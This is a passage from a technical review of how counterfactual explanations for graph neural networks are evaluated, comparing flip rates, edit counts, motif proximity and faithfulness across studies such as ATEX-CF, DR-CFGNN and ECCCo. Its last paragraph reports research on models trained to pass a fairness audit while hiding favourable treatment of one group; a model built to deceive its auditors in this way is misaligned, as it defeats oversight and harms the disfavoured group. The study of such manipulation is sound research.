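An ablation removes parts of a method to see how much each one contributes. Zhang and colleagues removed the edit-count term and the plausibility term from the sum that ATEX-CF minimises, using a GCN on Cora:

| Version | Flip rate | Edit count | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71% | 1.62 | 0.75 |
| No edit-count term | 70% | 1.66 | 0.71 |
| No plausibility term | 68% | 1.57 | 0.71 |
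| Neither term | 69% | 1.60 | 0.68 |

The ATEX-CF study concludes that the edit-count term keeps explanations short and the plausibility term keeps them realistic. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because the version with neither term makes slightly fewer edits than the full method. The differences between versions are also about as large as those between runs of the full method. In two other experiments on Cora with the same budget, the full method scored 69%, 1.66 and 0.72, almost the same as the scores of the version without the edit-count term.

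Pruning doesn't account for the small edit counts either. It lowered the average from 1.71 to 1.62.

The choice of edges to add matters far more. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GOttack's suggestions with randomly sampled edges, the flip rate fell from 69% to 46%, while the edit count barely changed, from 1.66 to 1.71. With Nettack's suggestions, the flip rate was 67%. So an attack is useful for finding candidate edges, but it doesn't have to be GOttack.

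The cost experiment described earlier, in which setting the cost of additions above the budget lowered the flip rate on Cora from 70% to 42%, supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with the default budget of 5. At a cost of 6, each addition exceeded the budget, and ATEX-CF flipped 43% of the predictions with an average of 1.59 deletions and a plausibility of 0.61. CF-GNNExplainer, which never adds edges, flipped 49% with the same budget and had a plausibility of 0.64.

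Most of ATEX-CF's advantage on Cora therefore seems to come from being allowed to add edges, not from a better search among deletions. The comparison may be a little unfair to ATEX-CF, whose search was designed for both kinds of edit. Zhang and colleagues take the experiment as a warning against penalizing additions too heavily. But if additions are impossible, as they may be for published papers, the relevant flip rate is 42% or 43%.

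### Do the five pitfalls disappear?

Zhang and colleagues are right that the new scores no longer penalize an explainer because the network ignores a planted motif. But the pitfalls arise from features of networks and datasets, and most of these features still affect them.

Bias terms cause the least trouble. *DT+GNN* (2022) gives a real example, using a GNN built from decision trees so that people can read its reasoning. The GNN was trained to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a ring, but it learned only to recognize houses and treated rings as "not houses". Deleting edges from a ring would not change that prediction, but adding the edge that turns the ring into a house would. The changed prediction would correctly show that the network's output depends on whether the graph contains a house.

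The escape works only if the explainer can add the edges it needs within its edit budget. If the missing pattern needs six new edges, an explainer limited to five edits fails, and one that can only delete edges would fail on every ring.

Redundant evidence is a harder problem to avoid. Suppose a network predicts a class whenever a graph contains at least one house, and one graph contains six separate houses. An explainer that deletes edges has to break all six, which takes at least six deletions, so it fails with a budget of five. This counts as a failure to explain in the flip rate, even though the cause is the abundance of evidence in the graph. The theoretical argument for additions describes the same situation, in which a node keeps its class as long as one supporting neighbour remains.

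Additions may still flip such a prediction, but then the explanation describes what would outweigh the evidence. It doesn't identify the evidence itself.

Redundancy also produces several equally small explanations, such as Alice's 996 possible links. In their theoretical appendix, Zhang and colleagues assume that there is only one minimal set of edits. They base this assumption on submodularity, which means that an edit's effect shrinks or stays the same as more edits are made. But submodularity doesn't guarantee a single minimal set. If every edit has the same fixed effect, submodularity holds, but all sets of the same size work equally well, so there can be many minimal sets.

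They suggest a fixed rule for choosing among several minimal sets, such as taking the first in lexicographic order. Alice's explanation would then depend on how someone had numbered the applicants. Each of the 996 links is a true counterfactual, so this is not an error, but a reader who sees only one may think that this person in particular mattered. Returning several explanations, as *GNNInterpreter* suggests, would help.

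PageRank did well on motif overlap without using the network, but an explainer can't do well on flip rate that way, because confirming a flip requires running the network. A trivial search can still reach a high flip rate, though, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the explainer is good.

On Cora, an exhaustive search over single edits could connect a paper to each of the other 2,707 papers in turn, delete each nearby edge in turn, and run the network after each edit. It would find every one-edit explanation, so it would flip at least as many predictions as ATEX-CF, which flips 46% when limited to one edit. Zhang and colleagues don't include this baseline. The closest they come is a version of ATEX-CF with random candidates, which flips 46% with five edits, only three points below CF-GNNExplainer.

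Villia and colleagues left a random baseline out of their node classification tests. They reason that random edits close to a node are much more likely to change its prediction, which makes the baseline less informative than for whole graphs. I think this is a reason to include the baseline, because if random edits flip many predictions, readers need that number to judge every other flip rate in the table.

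If a weak network never learned the motif, a flip still describes its behaviour correctly, which is an improvement over motif overlap. But a weak network's predictions may be easier to flip, which would make the explainer look better. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Cora, CF-GNNExplainer found a counterfactual for 54 of 280 correctly classified papers (19%) and for 76 of 220 misclassified ones (35%).

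This matters more when comparing papers than within one table, where all the methods explain the same network. Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues tested the reproducibility of five counterfactual explainers in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence* (2025). They saw the flip rate of CF² vary between 58% and 90%, depending on the classifier's performance and how they prepared the data. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracies for their networks, so it is hard to know what a flip rate of 72% or 90% would be in another study.

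Even within the paper, the numbers are hard to reconcile. The two groups of Cora papers add up to 130 flips out of 500, or 26%, but CF-GNNExplainer scores 49% on Cora in the main comparison. Both experiments used a GCN, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of architecture also matters. On the loan data, ATEX-CF flipped 68% of the predictions for a GCN, 47% for a graph attention network and 44% for a graph transformer. The attention-based networks' predictions may be harder to flip by changing a few edges, or the search may work less well on those networks.

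Zhang and colleagues report no results for CF-GNNExplainer on these two networks, but they analyse how its search can fail. An attention-based network gives each neighbour a weight a, and the weights add up to 1. The signal CF-GNNExplainer uses to adjust an edge contains the factor a(1 − a). If a node has ten similar neighbours, each weight is 0.1 and the factor is 0.09, and it shrinks further with more neighbours. CF-GNNExplainer then has almost no signal for choosing which edges to delete, even if deleting one of them would flip the prediction.

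ATEX-CF avoids this by estimating the effect of adding or deleting a whole edge, but its lead over other methods depends on the network. On the graph transformer, it flipped 44% of the predictions, only five points more than PGExplainer's 39%. Both methods averaged 1.66 edits, and plausibility was 0.50 for ATEX-CF and 0.45 for PGExplainer. ATEX-CF took about 8 seconds per node, while PGExplainer took 0.05 seconds.

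### How the scoring affects the comparison

Of the methods compared, only ATEX-CF minimises L, which determines the plausibility score. ATEX-CF may still be the best method, but the plausibility score exaggerates its lead.

The ablation gives a rough estimate of this advantage. Removing the plausibility term lowered ATEX-CF's plausibility on Cora from 0.75 to 0.71. Removing the edit-count term as well lowered it to 0.68, the same as C2Explainer, its closest competitor in plausibility on that dataset. Even then, ATEX-CF flipped more predictions than C2Explainer with fewer edits. Zhang and colleagues did not run this ablation on the synthetic datasets, where the plausibility gaps are much larger (0.71 against C2Explainer's 0.08 on BA-Shapes).

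A fairer test would use a measure of realism that no method in the comparison optimises. For citation networks, an evaluator could check whether each new link runs from a newer paper to an older one, or compare node degrees after the edits with those in the real network.

The treatment of the attacks has a larger effect. Nettack and GOttack always used all five edits, whereas ATEX-CF could stop early and then prune. The extra edits worsen the attacks' plausibility scores as well as their edit counts. If an average Cora paper gains one link to another average paper and clustering stays the same, the plausibility formula gives 0.71, compared with about 0.09 for five such links.

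An attack that stopped after one successful addition would therefore get about the same plausibility score as ATEX-CF. Many nodes flip after one edit; ATEX-CF flips 46% with a budget of one. The attacks score 0.10 and 0.13 on plausibility mostly because they made five edits. Testing whether their edges are less realistic would require stopping each attack at the first flip and pruning its edits in the same way.

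The attacks may also be at a disadvantage on flip rate. An attack tries to make the network misclassify a node, so it has little to do when the network already misclassifies that node. In a separate experiment on Cora with the same budget, GOttack succeeded on 225 of 280 correctly classified nodes, or 80%, compared with 53% in the main comparison. If the main comparison included many misclassified nodes, that could explain the gap, but Zhang and colleagues don't report separate flip rates for correctly classified and misclassified nodes.

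Mohammadi and colleagues made a fairer comparison on BA-Shapes. They gave Nettack the same restrictions as the explainers, so it could only delete edges within three steps of the node. They compared flip rates at equal numbers of edits. With few edits, Nettack flipped more predictions than CF² and CF-GNNExplainer did. But on molecules, another attack did worse than the explainer GCFExplainer, so attacks do not always outperform explainers.

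Averaging edit count and plausibility over only the successful flips also biases the results, often against ATEX-CF. On Cora, ATEX-CF flips 72% of the predictions and CF-GNNExplainer flips 49%, so ATEX-CF's averages probably include more of the difficult papers. Its lead in average edit count, 1.63 to 1.70, may therefore understate its advantage. On Tree-Cycles, the bias favors ATEX-CF because C2Explainer flips more predictions.

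The cost experiment shows that these averages can mislead. With a budget of five, raising the cost of an addition from 1 to 5 improved ATEX-CF's average edit count from 1.66 to 1.35 but lowered its flip rate from 69% to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues partly address this by plotting flip rates on Cora at different edit budgets. ATEX-CF's flip rate rises from 46% with one edit to 76% with 15, and stays well above the other methods' rates. This is better evidence for ATEX-CF than its average edit count, because the flip rate at each budget includes every node. However, the plot still compares methods that may add edges with methods that may not. Separate curves for deletions only, additions only and both would show how much of ATEX-CF's lead remains when all methods may make the same kinds of edits.

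Zhang and colleagues could also use the loan data to check for flips that the lender's rule forbids, by reporting the flip rate separately for rejected applicants with incomes of 5 or less. Their single flip rate for all applicants counts any such flips as successes for the explainer and doesn't show whether any occurred.

### Motif changes without a motif score

Although Zhang and colleagues reject comparison with motifs, they write that ATEX-CF "reliably discovers the minimal motif changes needed" on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. They report flip rates, edit counts and plausibility for these datasets, but not motif overlap.

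The claim that the changes are minimal is fairly well supported on BA-Shapes. The average explanation has 1.24 edits, and every successful explanation has at least one, so at least 76% of them have exactly one edit, the fewest that could flip a prediction.

Calling them motif changes has much less support. On average, 1.21 of the 1.24 edits are additions, and only 0.03 are deletions. Lucic and colleagues' rule, which requires every deleted edge to lie inside the motif, would therefore apply to almost none of the edits. An added edge might connect two corners of the same house or connect the node to a distant part of the graph.

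On Tree-Cycles, *DT+GNN* shows how an edit could flip a prediction without changing the motif. Its readable network used nodes with exactly two edges, and then their neighbours, to tell the rings from the tree, without tracing the ring. Giving a ring node's neighbours one extra edge each could flip such a network's prediction while leaving all six edges of the ring in place. That edit would explain the network accurately, but it would contradict the claim that ATEX-CF had found a change to the ring.

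## What happens when both standards score the same explanations

The ATEX-CF study reports no motif scores, so it can't show whether explanations that flip predictions with few edits also lead to the planted motif. In their September 2026 comparison, Villia and colleagues report flip rate, edit count and minimality on synthetic data. They also report motif proximity, which is the share of an explanation's edits that touch at least one node of the motif.

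Unlike motif overlap, motif proximity can score added edges. It is also lenient, because it gives full credit to an edge from the corner of a house motif to a distant node.

For graph classification, Villia and colleagues compared five published explainers and a brute-force search called Random. Of the explainers, CF² only deletes edges, while D4Explainer, RSGG-CE, GIST and GCFExplainer can also add them. For node classification, they tested CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and D4Explainer.

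Each synthetic graph has 25 nodes and consists of a random part with a motif attached. In BA-2Motifs (the BA2Motif dataset described earlier), the motif is a five-node ring or a house. BA-3Motifs adds a third class with a five-node clique, in which every pair of nodes is connected, and BA-4Motifs adds a fourth with a four-node clique. In a three-class version of BA-2Motifs, a third of the graphs are missing one edge of their motif and form their own class.

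### A brute-force search against trained explainers

Random is the simple baseline, which tries combinations of at most two edge deletions and two edge additions. It starts with the smallest combinations and stops at the first one that flips the prediction. It needs no training and doesn't estimate which edges matter. A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges allows about 12 million combinations, but on BA-2Motifs the search took 0.2 seconds per graph because the first edits it tried often flipped the prediction.

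| Dataset | Random: flip rate | Random: edits | Random: motif proximity | CF²: flip rate | CF²: edits | CF²: motif proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 79% | 5.06 | 0.59 |
| BA-2Motifs, three classes | 100% | 1.00 | 0.24 | 49% | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| BA-3Motifs | 100% | 1.27 | 0.60 | 68% | 12.91 | 0.60 |
| BA-4Motifs | 100% | 1.24 | 0.65 | 61% | 6.82 | 0.97 |

Random also has a perfect minimality ratio on every dataset, because it tries a set of edits only after trying the smaller sets inside it. CF² scores between 0.29 and 0.44 on these four datasets.

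Villia and colleagues describe Random's motif proximity as low and conclude that flips and small edits are not enough to judge an explanation. But most of the trained explainers scored even lower. Random matched or beat all of them on two of the four datasets, BA-2Motifs (where they scored 0.27 to 0.59) and BA-3Motifs (0.27 to 0.60). Only CF² beat Random on BA-4Motifs, but Random came last on the three-class version.

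The two standards disagree most clearly on BA-4Motifs, where Random does much better than CF² on flips, edits and minimality but much worse on motif proximity. CF² scores 0.97 on motif proximity by deleting about seven edges per graph, more than the five in a ring or the six in a house. From such an explanation, a reader can learn that the motif matters but not which part of it.

How closely the two standards agree across all six methods depends on the dataset. Ranking the methods by edit count and by motif proximity gives similar orders on BA-2Motifs, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical orders). The correlation is 0.35 on BA-3Motifs, 0.14 on BA-4Motifs and −0.06 on the three-class version. These figures are rough because there are only six methods, and GCFExplainer and D4Explainer had an advantage. Both can return several counterfactuals for one graph, and the edit counts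 are for the best one. On BA-4Motifs, GCFExplainer's best counterfactual averaged 1 edit, while its first averaged 29.66.

The node classification results show the same lack of connection. On BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer flipped every prediction with 1.10 deletions on average, while D4Explainer flipped 53% with 34.9 edits, yet both had a motif proximity of 0.64.

That 0.64 is surprising because CF-GNNExplainer scored 96% on BA-Shapes under the stricter rule of Lucic and colleagues. On Tree-Cycles, it scored 94% under that rule, but its motif proximity was 0.59. The two groups trained different networks and may also have run the explainer differently.

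### Flips that leave the motif alone

Each of Random's explanations on BA-2Motifs contains exactly one edit, so a motif proximity of 0.60 means that the edit touched the motif in 60% of the graphs. In the other 40%, a single edit outside the motif was enough to flip the prediction.

CF²'s nearly identical score of 0.59 can't be read this way. Its explanations average five edits and have a minimality ratio of 0.38, so some of the edits outside the motif may be redundant.

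In an average BA-2Motifs graph, a randomly chosen deletion touches the motif about 25% of the time and a randomly chosen addition about 38% of the time. Random's score is well above both, so the motif does matter to the network. But in 40% of the graphs, the network's prediction can be changed without modifying the motif. Villia and colleagues' statement that in these datasets "altering the prediction requires modifying the motif" is therefore true of the labels but not always of the network's predictions.

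Such a flip may be an artefact. The random part of a BA-2Motifs graph is a tree, so deleting any edge there cuts the graph in two, and adding one creates a ring where the training graphs never had one. The network's output on such an unfamiliar graph may follow no meaningful pattern. If so, the flip explains nothing and deserves a low motif score.

Alternatively, the network may really respond to something besides the motif. Fontanesi and colleagues showed that average degree separates the two classes, since a graph has 25 edges with a ring and 26 with a house. If the network effectively classifies by edge count, adding an edge anywhere changes its prediction from "ring" to "house". Or it may respond to triangles, which only houses contain in the original data, and an added edge can close a triangle in the random part of the graph too. In both cases, motif proximity penalises an edit outside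 the motif even though it correctly explains the network's prediction.

The three-class version gives some support to edge counting. Suppose half of the incomplete motifs were rings and half were houses. A graph whose house has lost an edge would have 25 edges, the same as a graph with an intact ring. A classifier that only counted edges would mistake these graphs, a sixth of the total, for rings. It would get the rest right, so its accuracy would be about 83%.

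An earlier paper from the same group, *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026), reports the same scores for Random and CF² and gives the network's actual accuracy as 82%. This could be a coincidence. However, Random's motif proximity on this dataset, 0.24, is also about what random deletions would give, as one would expect if the location of an edit hardly mattered. The network's design also makes edge counting easy, because all nodes start with identical features and the network averages over them before it predicts a class.

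### Tests that could separate the two explanations

If a flip reflects something the network relies on, an evaluator should be able to state a rule and use it to predict which other edits will flip the output. A 25-node graph has 300 pairs of nodes, so the evaluator can test every single-edge change with 300 runs of the network.

For graphs with a ring, the evaluator would sort the edges added outside the motif by whether they close a triangle. A network that counts edges should flip its prediction for both groups, and flip it back if the evaluator then deletes an unrelated edge. A network that detects triangles should flip its prediction only when the added edge closes one. If no rule found on some graphs predicts the flips on others, an artefact becomes the more likely explanation.

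Random does not provide this information because it stops at the first flip. A graph where it found an edit outside the motif may also have one inside.

*GNNInterpreter* describes a test of this kind on a network with an accuracy of 0.9964. The researchers wrote a rule based on what their generated explanation had in common with the planted motif, a four-node clique. The clique and seven other patterns satisfied the rule. Those seven belonged to a different class, but the network was highly likely to put graphs containing them in the clique's class. An edit that flips the network's prediction by building one of those seven patterns would be informative about the network even though it does not involve the planted motif.

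*DT+GNN* gives an example from PROTEINS, a real dataset. Its readable network separates enzymes from other proteins by counting how many nodes represent certain chemical structures, and does not use how those nodes are connected. A benchmark that treated some arrangement of edges as the correct explanation would be wrong for this network.

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each one detects a particular chemical motif. Checks on millions of molecules found no errors. If an explanation of one of these networks misses the motif, the error must come from the explainer, because the network cannot have learned a shortcut.

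Matuszek and colleagues tested explainers that assign importance scores rather than counterfactual explainers. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than chance. Integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to the input as the input is scaled up from zero, did best. With one of two designs for the final step of the network, it ranked every motif atom above every non-motif atom in all the tested molecules for 11 of the 14 networks.

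They also built two networks that detect the same motif and make identical predictions on molecules. Integrated gradients explained the first perfectly but gave importance to surrounding atoms in the second. A counterfactual search that only runs the network and compares predictions would avoid this problem, as long as the two networks agree on the edited inputs.

Motif proximity would be a fair measure of deletions on these networks. An explainer that deletes a bond outside the motif has made a redundant edit, because the motif stays in place and the prediction that it is present cannot flip. But this measure tests only the explainer. To find out what the trained network for BA-2Motifs relies on, the evaluator still has to predict flips on new graphs.

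### Necessity, sufficiency and motif scores

In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, which introduced CF², Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) had already checked whether the two standards agree. They scored explanations against known motifs and also by two shares that need no motif, which they call necessity (how often removing the explanation changes the prediction) and sufficiency (how often the explanation alone preserves it). Amara and colleagues' characterization score uses the same two shares.

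If deleting one edge of a house-shaped subgraph flips a prediction, that edge counts as necessary. It is probably not sufficient, because a single edge does not look like a house. Tan and colleagues combine the shares of necessary and sufficient explanations using the characterization score's formula, so a high score requires both shares to be high.

They compared four explainers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Mutag₀, a set of 2,301 molecules. To build Mutag₀, they kept only mutagenic molecules that contain a benzene ring with an NO₂ group and non-mutagenic molecules that don't, so this structure determines the label. The motif score is F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way. These are the results for two of the datasets, in percent:

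| Explainer | BA-Shapes: motif F1 | BA-Shapes: necessity | BA-Shapes: combined | Mutag₀: motif F1 | Mutag₀: necessity | Mutag₀: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 66.6 | 76.7 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 98.7 |
| Gem | 64.2 | 61.4 | 56.5 | 54.7 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 60.1 | 72.2 | 55.9 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 82.7 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 56.8 | 75.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 96.3 | 13.9 |

The combined score ranks the four explainers in the same order as motif F1 on all three datasets. Tan and colleagues conclude that when no motif is available, one can have "good confidence" that the combined score would rank the same explainer first.

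This depends entirely on sufficiency, which on its own also ranks the explainers in the same order as motif F1 on every dataset. Necessity puts CF² first on BA-Shapes and Mutag₀ but reverses the order of the other three explainers, and on Tree-Cycles all four score 100%.

Necessity is the relevant measure for counterfactual explanations because it is the flip rate for deletions. Sufficiency measures whether the edges preserve the prediction on their own, which a counterfactual explainer isn't designed to achieve. It also has no clear meaning for an added edge, since that edge isn't in the original graph. CF-GNNExplainer comes last on Mutag₀, even though removing its explanations flips 96.3% of the predictions, because its explanations average under eight edges, about half as many as the others. Larger explanations tend to cover more of the motif and preserve the prediction, which may be why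 sufficiency and motif F1 agree so well.

The check has other limits. Four explainers are very few for a ranking, and Tan and colleagues set the number of edges that GNNExplainer and Gem returned, using the size of the motif on the two synthetic datasets. The two standards also ought to agree if the networks do rely on the motifs in these datasets, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a network that counts edges.

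### Directing the edits towards the motif

The completion-aware framework that Villia and colleagues published in June 2026, called DR-CFGNN, gets much higher motif scores than the explainers in their September comparison. It works in stages:

1. It runs SubgraphX, a factual explainer, to find the part of the graph that supports the current prediction.
2. It deletes a few edges, but only within that part.
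3. A second network, trained to predict missing edges, proposes additions. It can also take the desired new class into account.
4. It runs the classifier on many combinations of these edits and ranks the successful ones, favouring large confidence drops and few edits.

DR-CFGNN has an optional first stage that removes edges that look like noise. On the synthetic datasets, the four versions of the method had motif proximity between 0.86 and 0.98, 1.15 to 1.83 edits on average, and minimality ratios of at least 0.98. On BA-2Motifs, DR-CFGNN did better than Random on motif proximity, but Random still flipped more predictions (100%, compared with 87% to 93%) with fewer edits (1, compared with about 1.4).

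Random found a one-edit flip outside the motif for 40% of the BA-2Motifs graphs, and DR-CFGNN found a flip with at least one edit touching the motif for more than 80%, so at least a fifth of the graphs have both kinds of explanation. For these graphs, checking whether the prediction flips and counting the edits gives little reason to prefer the explanation that touches the motif. A reader who sees only one of the two explanations gets an incomplete picture of the network.

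The researchers point out that DR-CFGNN does not optimise motif proximity, but their settings do use knowledge of the motifs. On most of the synthetic datasets, they limited the supporting part to six nodes because the motifs have five and one more node connects them to the rest of the graph. They also based the maximum number of edits on how many it takes to turn one motif into another. The network that proposes additions learns from the edges in the dataset, not from the classifier's predictions, so it tends to suggest edges that are typical of the data. The classifier confirms that every reported flip is real, but the edits are near the motif partly because of how the method works.

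On real data, there is no motif to aim for, and the advantage over brute force mostly disappears:

| Dataset | DR-CFGNN: flip rate | DR-CFGNN: edits | Random: flip rate | Random: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP (molecules) | 81% | 3.00 | 65% | 1.57 |
| Twitter | 42% | 4.47 | 44% | 1.42 |
| Graph-SST5 (sentences) | 48% | 3.58 | 54% | 1.36 |

These figures are for the version without noise removal or a target class. DR-CFGNN isn't clearly faster either. On Twitter it took 6.5 seconds per graph plus 81 seconds for SubgraphX, compared with 59 seconds for Random.

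The June paper also measured whether explainers suggest the same edits after a small random change to the graph, usually affecting one edge or node. An overlap of 1 means identical edits. DR-CFGNN's overlap was between 0.79 and 0.95, but RSGG-CE's was below 0.07 on every dataset. RSGG-CE also had a motif proximity of about 0.3 on the synthetic data, close to chance, so its edits seem to depend on few stable features of the graph or the network. Applying the same edit to slightly different graphs would test more directly whether a flip is an artefact, because it would distinguish an unstable flip from an unstable explainer.

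### Comparing explanations with random orderings

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, July 2026) builds the random baseline into the score. Its framework uses no ground-truth explanations. It takes explainers that rank edges or features by importance and measures how the prediction changes as an evaluator removes edges or replaces feature values in that order.

*Effective compactness* is the number of removals needed to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100. This is an edit count for a fixed order of deletions. *Pertinence* measures whether the order is any better than a random one. Let C(k) be the model's output after removing the k highest-ranked edges, R(k) its output after removing k edges in random order, and K the effective compactness. Then

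pertinence = (1/K) · Σ 1[C(k) < R(k)]

where the sum runs over k from 1 to K, and the score is an average over at least 30 random orders. A value of 1 means that the explainer's order always lowered the output more than the random order did. The researchers treat 0.5 as the level of a random ranking, but a tie counts against the explainer, so a score slightly below 0.5 does not prove that a ranking is worse than random.

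Nerini and colleagues tested eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. For edges in node classification, some of the results were:

| Explainer | Pertinence | Effective compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 61.4 |

GNNExplainer's edge rankings are barely better than random here, which fits its poor results on the hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues. It did much better on node features, with a pertinence of 0.90. The two studies reach different conclusions about input × gradient, which multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to it. Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default for most tasks, but it failed on the hand-built networks when their final step kept the output close to 0 or 1,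 because the sensitivity could vanish even though the prediction depended on the input.

Even with the best explainer, it took 37 edge deletions on average to change a prediction, whereas a direct search for a counterfactual often needs only one or two. Ranking edges by importance is therefore a poor substitute for that search. Graphs missing dozens of edges may also be very unrealistic, and the framework does not measure plausibility.

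The researchers leave counterfactual explainers to future work. They could have computed motif scores for the same explanations on BA-Shapes, one of the study's datasets, but they report none.

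## Whether a small, realistic flip shows what the model relies on

Even when an edit flips a prediction, the edited part may not be what the model relied on for the original prediction, because quite different edits can flip it too.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, illustrate this with handwritten digits. They trained a simple network to recognise the digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three explainers to turn a 9 into a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9, Schut returned one that looks like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

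All three images flip the network's prediction. The first scores best on closeness to the original and the third scores best on realism, but neither score depends on how the network recognises a 7.

### The same search produces adversarial examples

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) points out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can both come from minimising the sum that Wachter and colleagues used. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be. ATEX-CF uses this overlap by taking its candidate additions from an attack.

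Freiesleben nevertheless sees two differences. Let f be the model and d the distance:

- A counterfactual is an input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) for which d(x, x′) is as small as possible.
- An adversarial example is an input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) < ε that the model also misclassifies. The attacker chooses ε.

He considers misclassification the more important difference and supports this view with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier is right about every image that has a correct label. One can still find the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9, and the classifier will correctly classify the result as a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same.

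This also helps explain why the search tends to produce adversarial examples for images. The training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest image with a different prediction is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer features, with simpler dependencies between them, and sparse edits often leave those dependencies intact.

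Browne and Swift (2020), whose view Freiesleben disputes, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They argue that an edit found with a badly chosen distance measure may be less relevant but is still a potential explanation. The difference, they say, is whether people can put the edit into words, as they can with a change in income but not with changes to scattered pixels.

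There is some evidence that adversarial edits can reveal what a model uses. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that adversarial examples can arise when small changes disrupt features that predict the label well but that people don't use. If so, an edit that looks like noise may alter something the model relies on.

Whether a flip is a misclassification can't show what the model relies on, because that depends on the true label as well as on the model. The imagined loan network uses neighbours' incomes. If Alice adds a link to a billionaire, she has four connections and qualifies under the lender's rule, so the network's new prediction is correct. If an applicant with an income of 4 adds the same link and the network predicts approval, the prediction is wrong. Under Freiesleben's definition, only the second edit can be adversarial, even though both flips have the same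 cause.

An adversarial edit thus reveals something true about the model, as Browne and Swift's view implies. But it explains little until someone finds a rule that predicts other flips. The same is true of the single edits outside the motif that flip predictions on BA-2Motifs.

### When a second model supplies the realism

One response is to search only among realistic inputs. REVISE does this with a type of autoencoder that can generate new images. It changes the autoencoder's compressed version of the image, rather than the pixels, until the image generated from it flips the model's prediction.

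The result now depends on both the classifier and the autoencoder. Suppose a classifier recognises ordinary 7s but also calls any digit a 7 if one corner pixel is bright. No training image has a bright corner, so the autoencoder is unlikely to generate one. REVISE would return a well-formed 7, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the classifier also responds to the corner pixel.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two questions. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real examples of the new class, and faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about that class. To measure the second, they generate examples from the classifier itself:

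1. Start with a random input.
2. Change it slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's raw score for the new class, and add a little random noise.
3. Repeat many times and keep the result, then start again from another random input.

They then compute two averages for a counterfactual x′:

unfaithfulness = mean distance from x′ to the generated examples

implausibility = mean distance from x′ to real examples of the new class

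Their own explainer, ECCCo, minimises a sum of four terms. The first two are the usual ones for the prediction and the distance from the original. The third is the energy, the negative of the model's raw score for the new class. The fourth penalises uncertainty, measured by how many classes the model cannot rule out after calibration on held-out data. ECCCo+ runs the same search on a version of the data with fewer dimensions.

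These are results for the California housing data, where lower is better:

| Explainer | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| ECCCo without the energy term | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
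| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

A joint energy model is trained both to classify and to give real examples a lower energy than generated ones, so it learns something about what realistic inputs look like. For these models, REVISE's counterfactuals are about as faithful as ECCCo's and only slightly more plausible. For ordinary networks, faithfulness and plausibility conflict, and ECCCo's counterfactuals are the most faithful but the least plausible.

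Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations of the data. That would fit with how poorly ECCCo's counterfactuals did in Bilkhoo and colleagues' outlier check. An unrealistic counterfactual would then be a sign of a problem with the model.

The faithfulness scores should be read with some caution, though, because ECCCo minimises energy and the measure compares its output with examples generated by lowering the same energy. Without the energy term, ECCCo scores practically the same as Wachter and colleagues' method. The differences on the handwritten digits are also tiny. Unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo and 0.248 for REVISE with the simple network, and 0.248 for both with a convolutional network.

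The measure also gives higher scores to inputs that are typical of what the model associates with approval. An edit that barely gets the applicant approved may be far from those inputs and score badly, even if it identifies exactly what blocked the loan, which is what a rejected applicant would want to know. The measure does not work for decision trees, because generating the examples requires gradients.

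### Models whose counterfactuals look fair

Someone can also train a model to mislead an auditor. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) considered an auditor who checks whether a model treats two groups equally by comparing how much their members would have to change to get a better outcome. They trained models that pass this check, but after a small, specific change to the data of people in the favoured group, the explainer finds a much easier way for them to get the better outcome.

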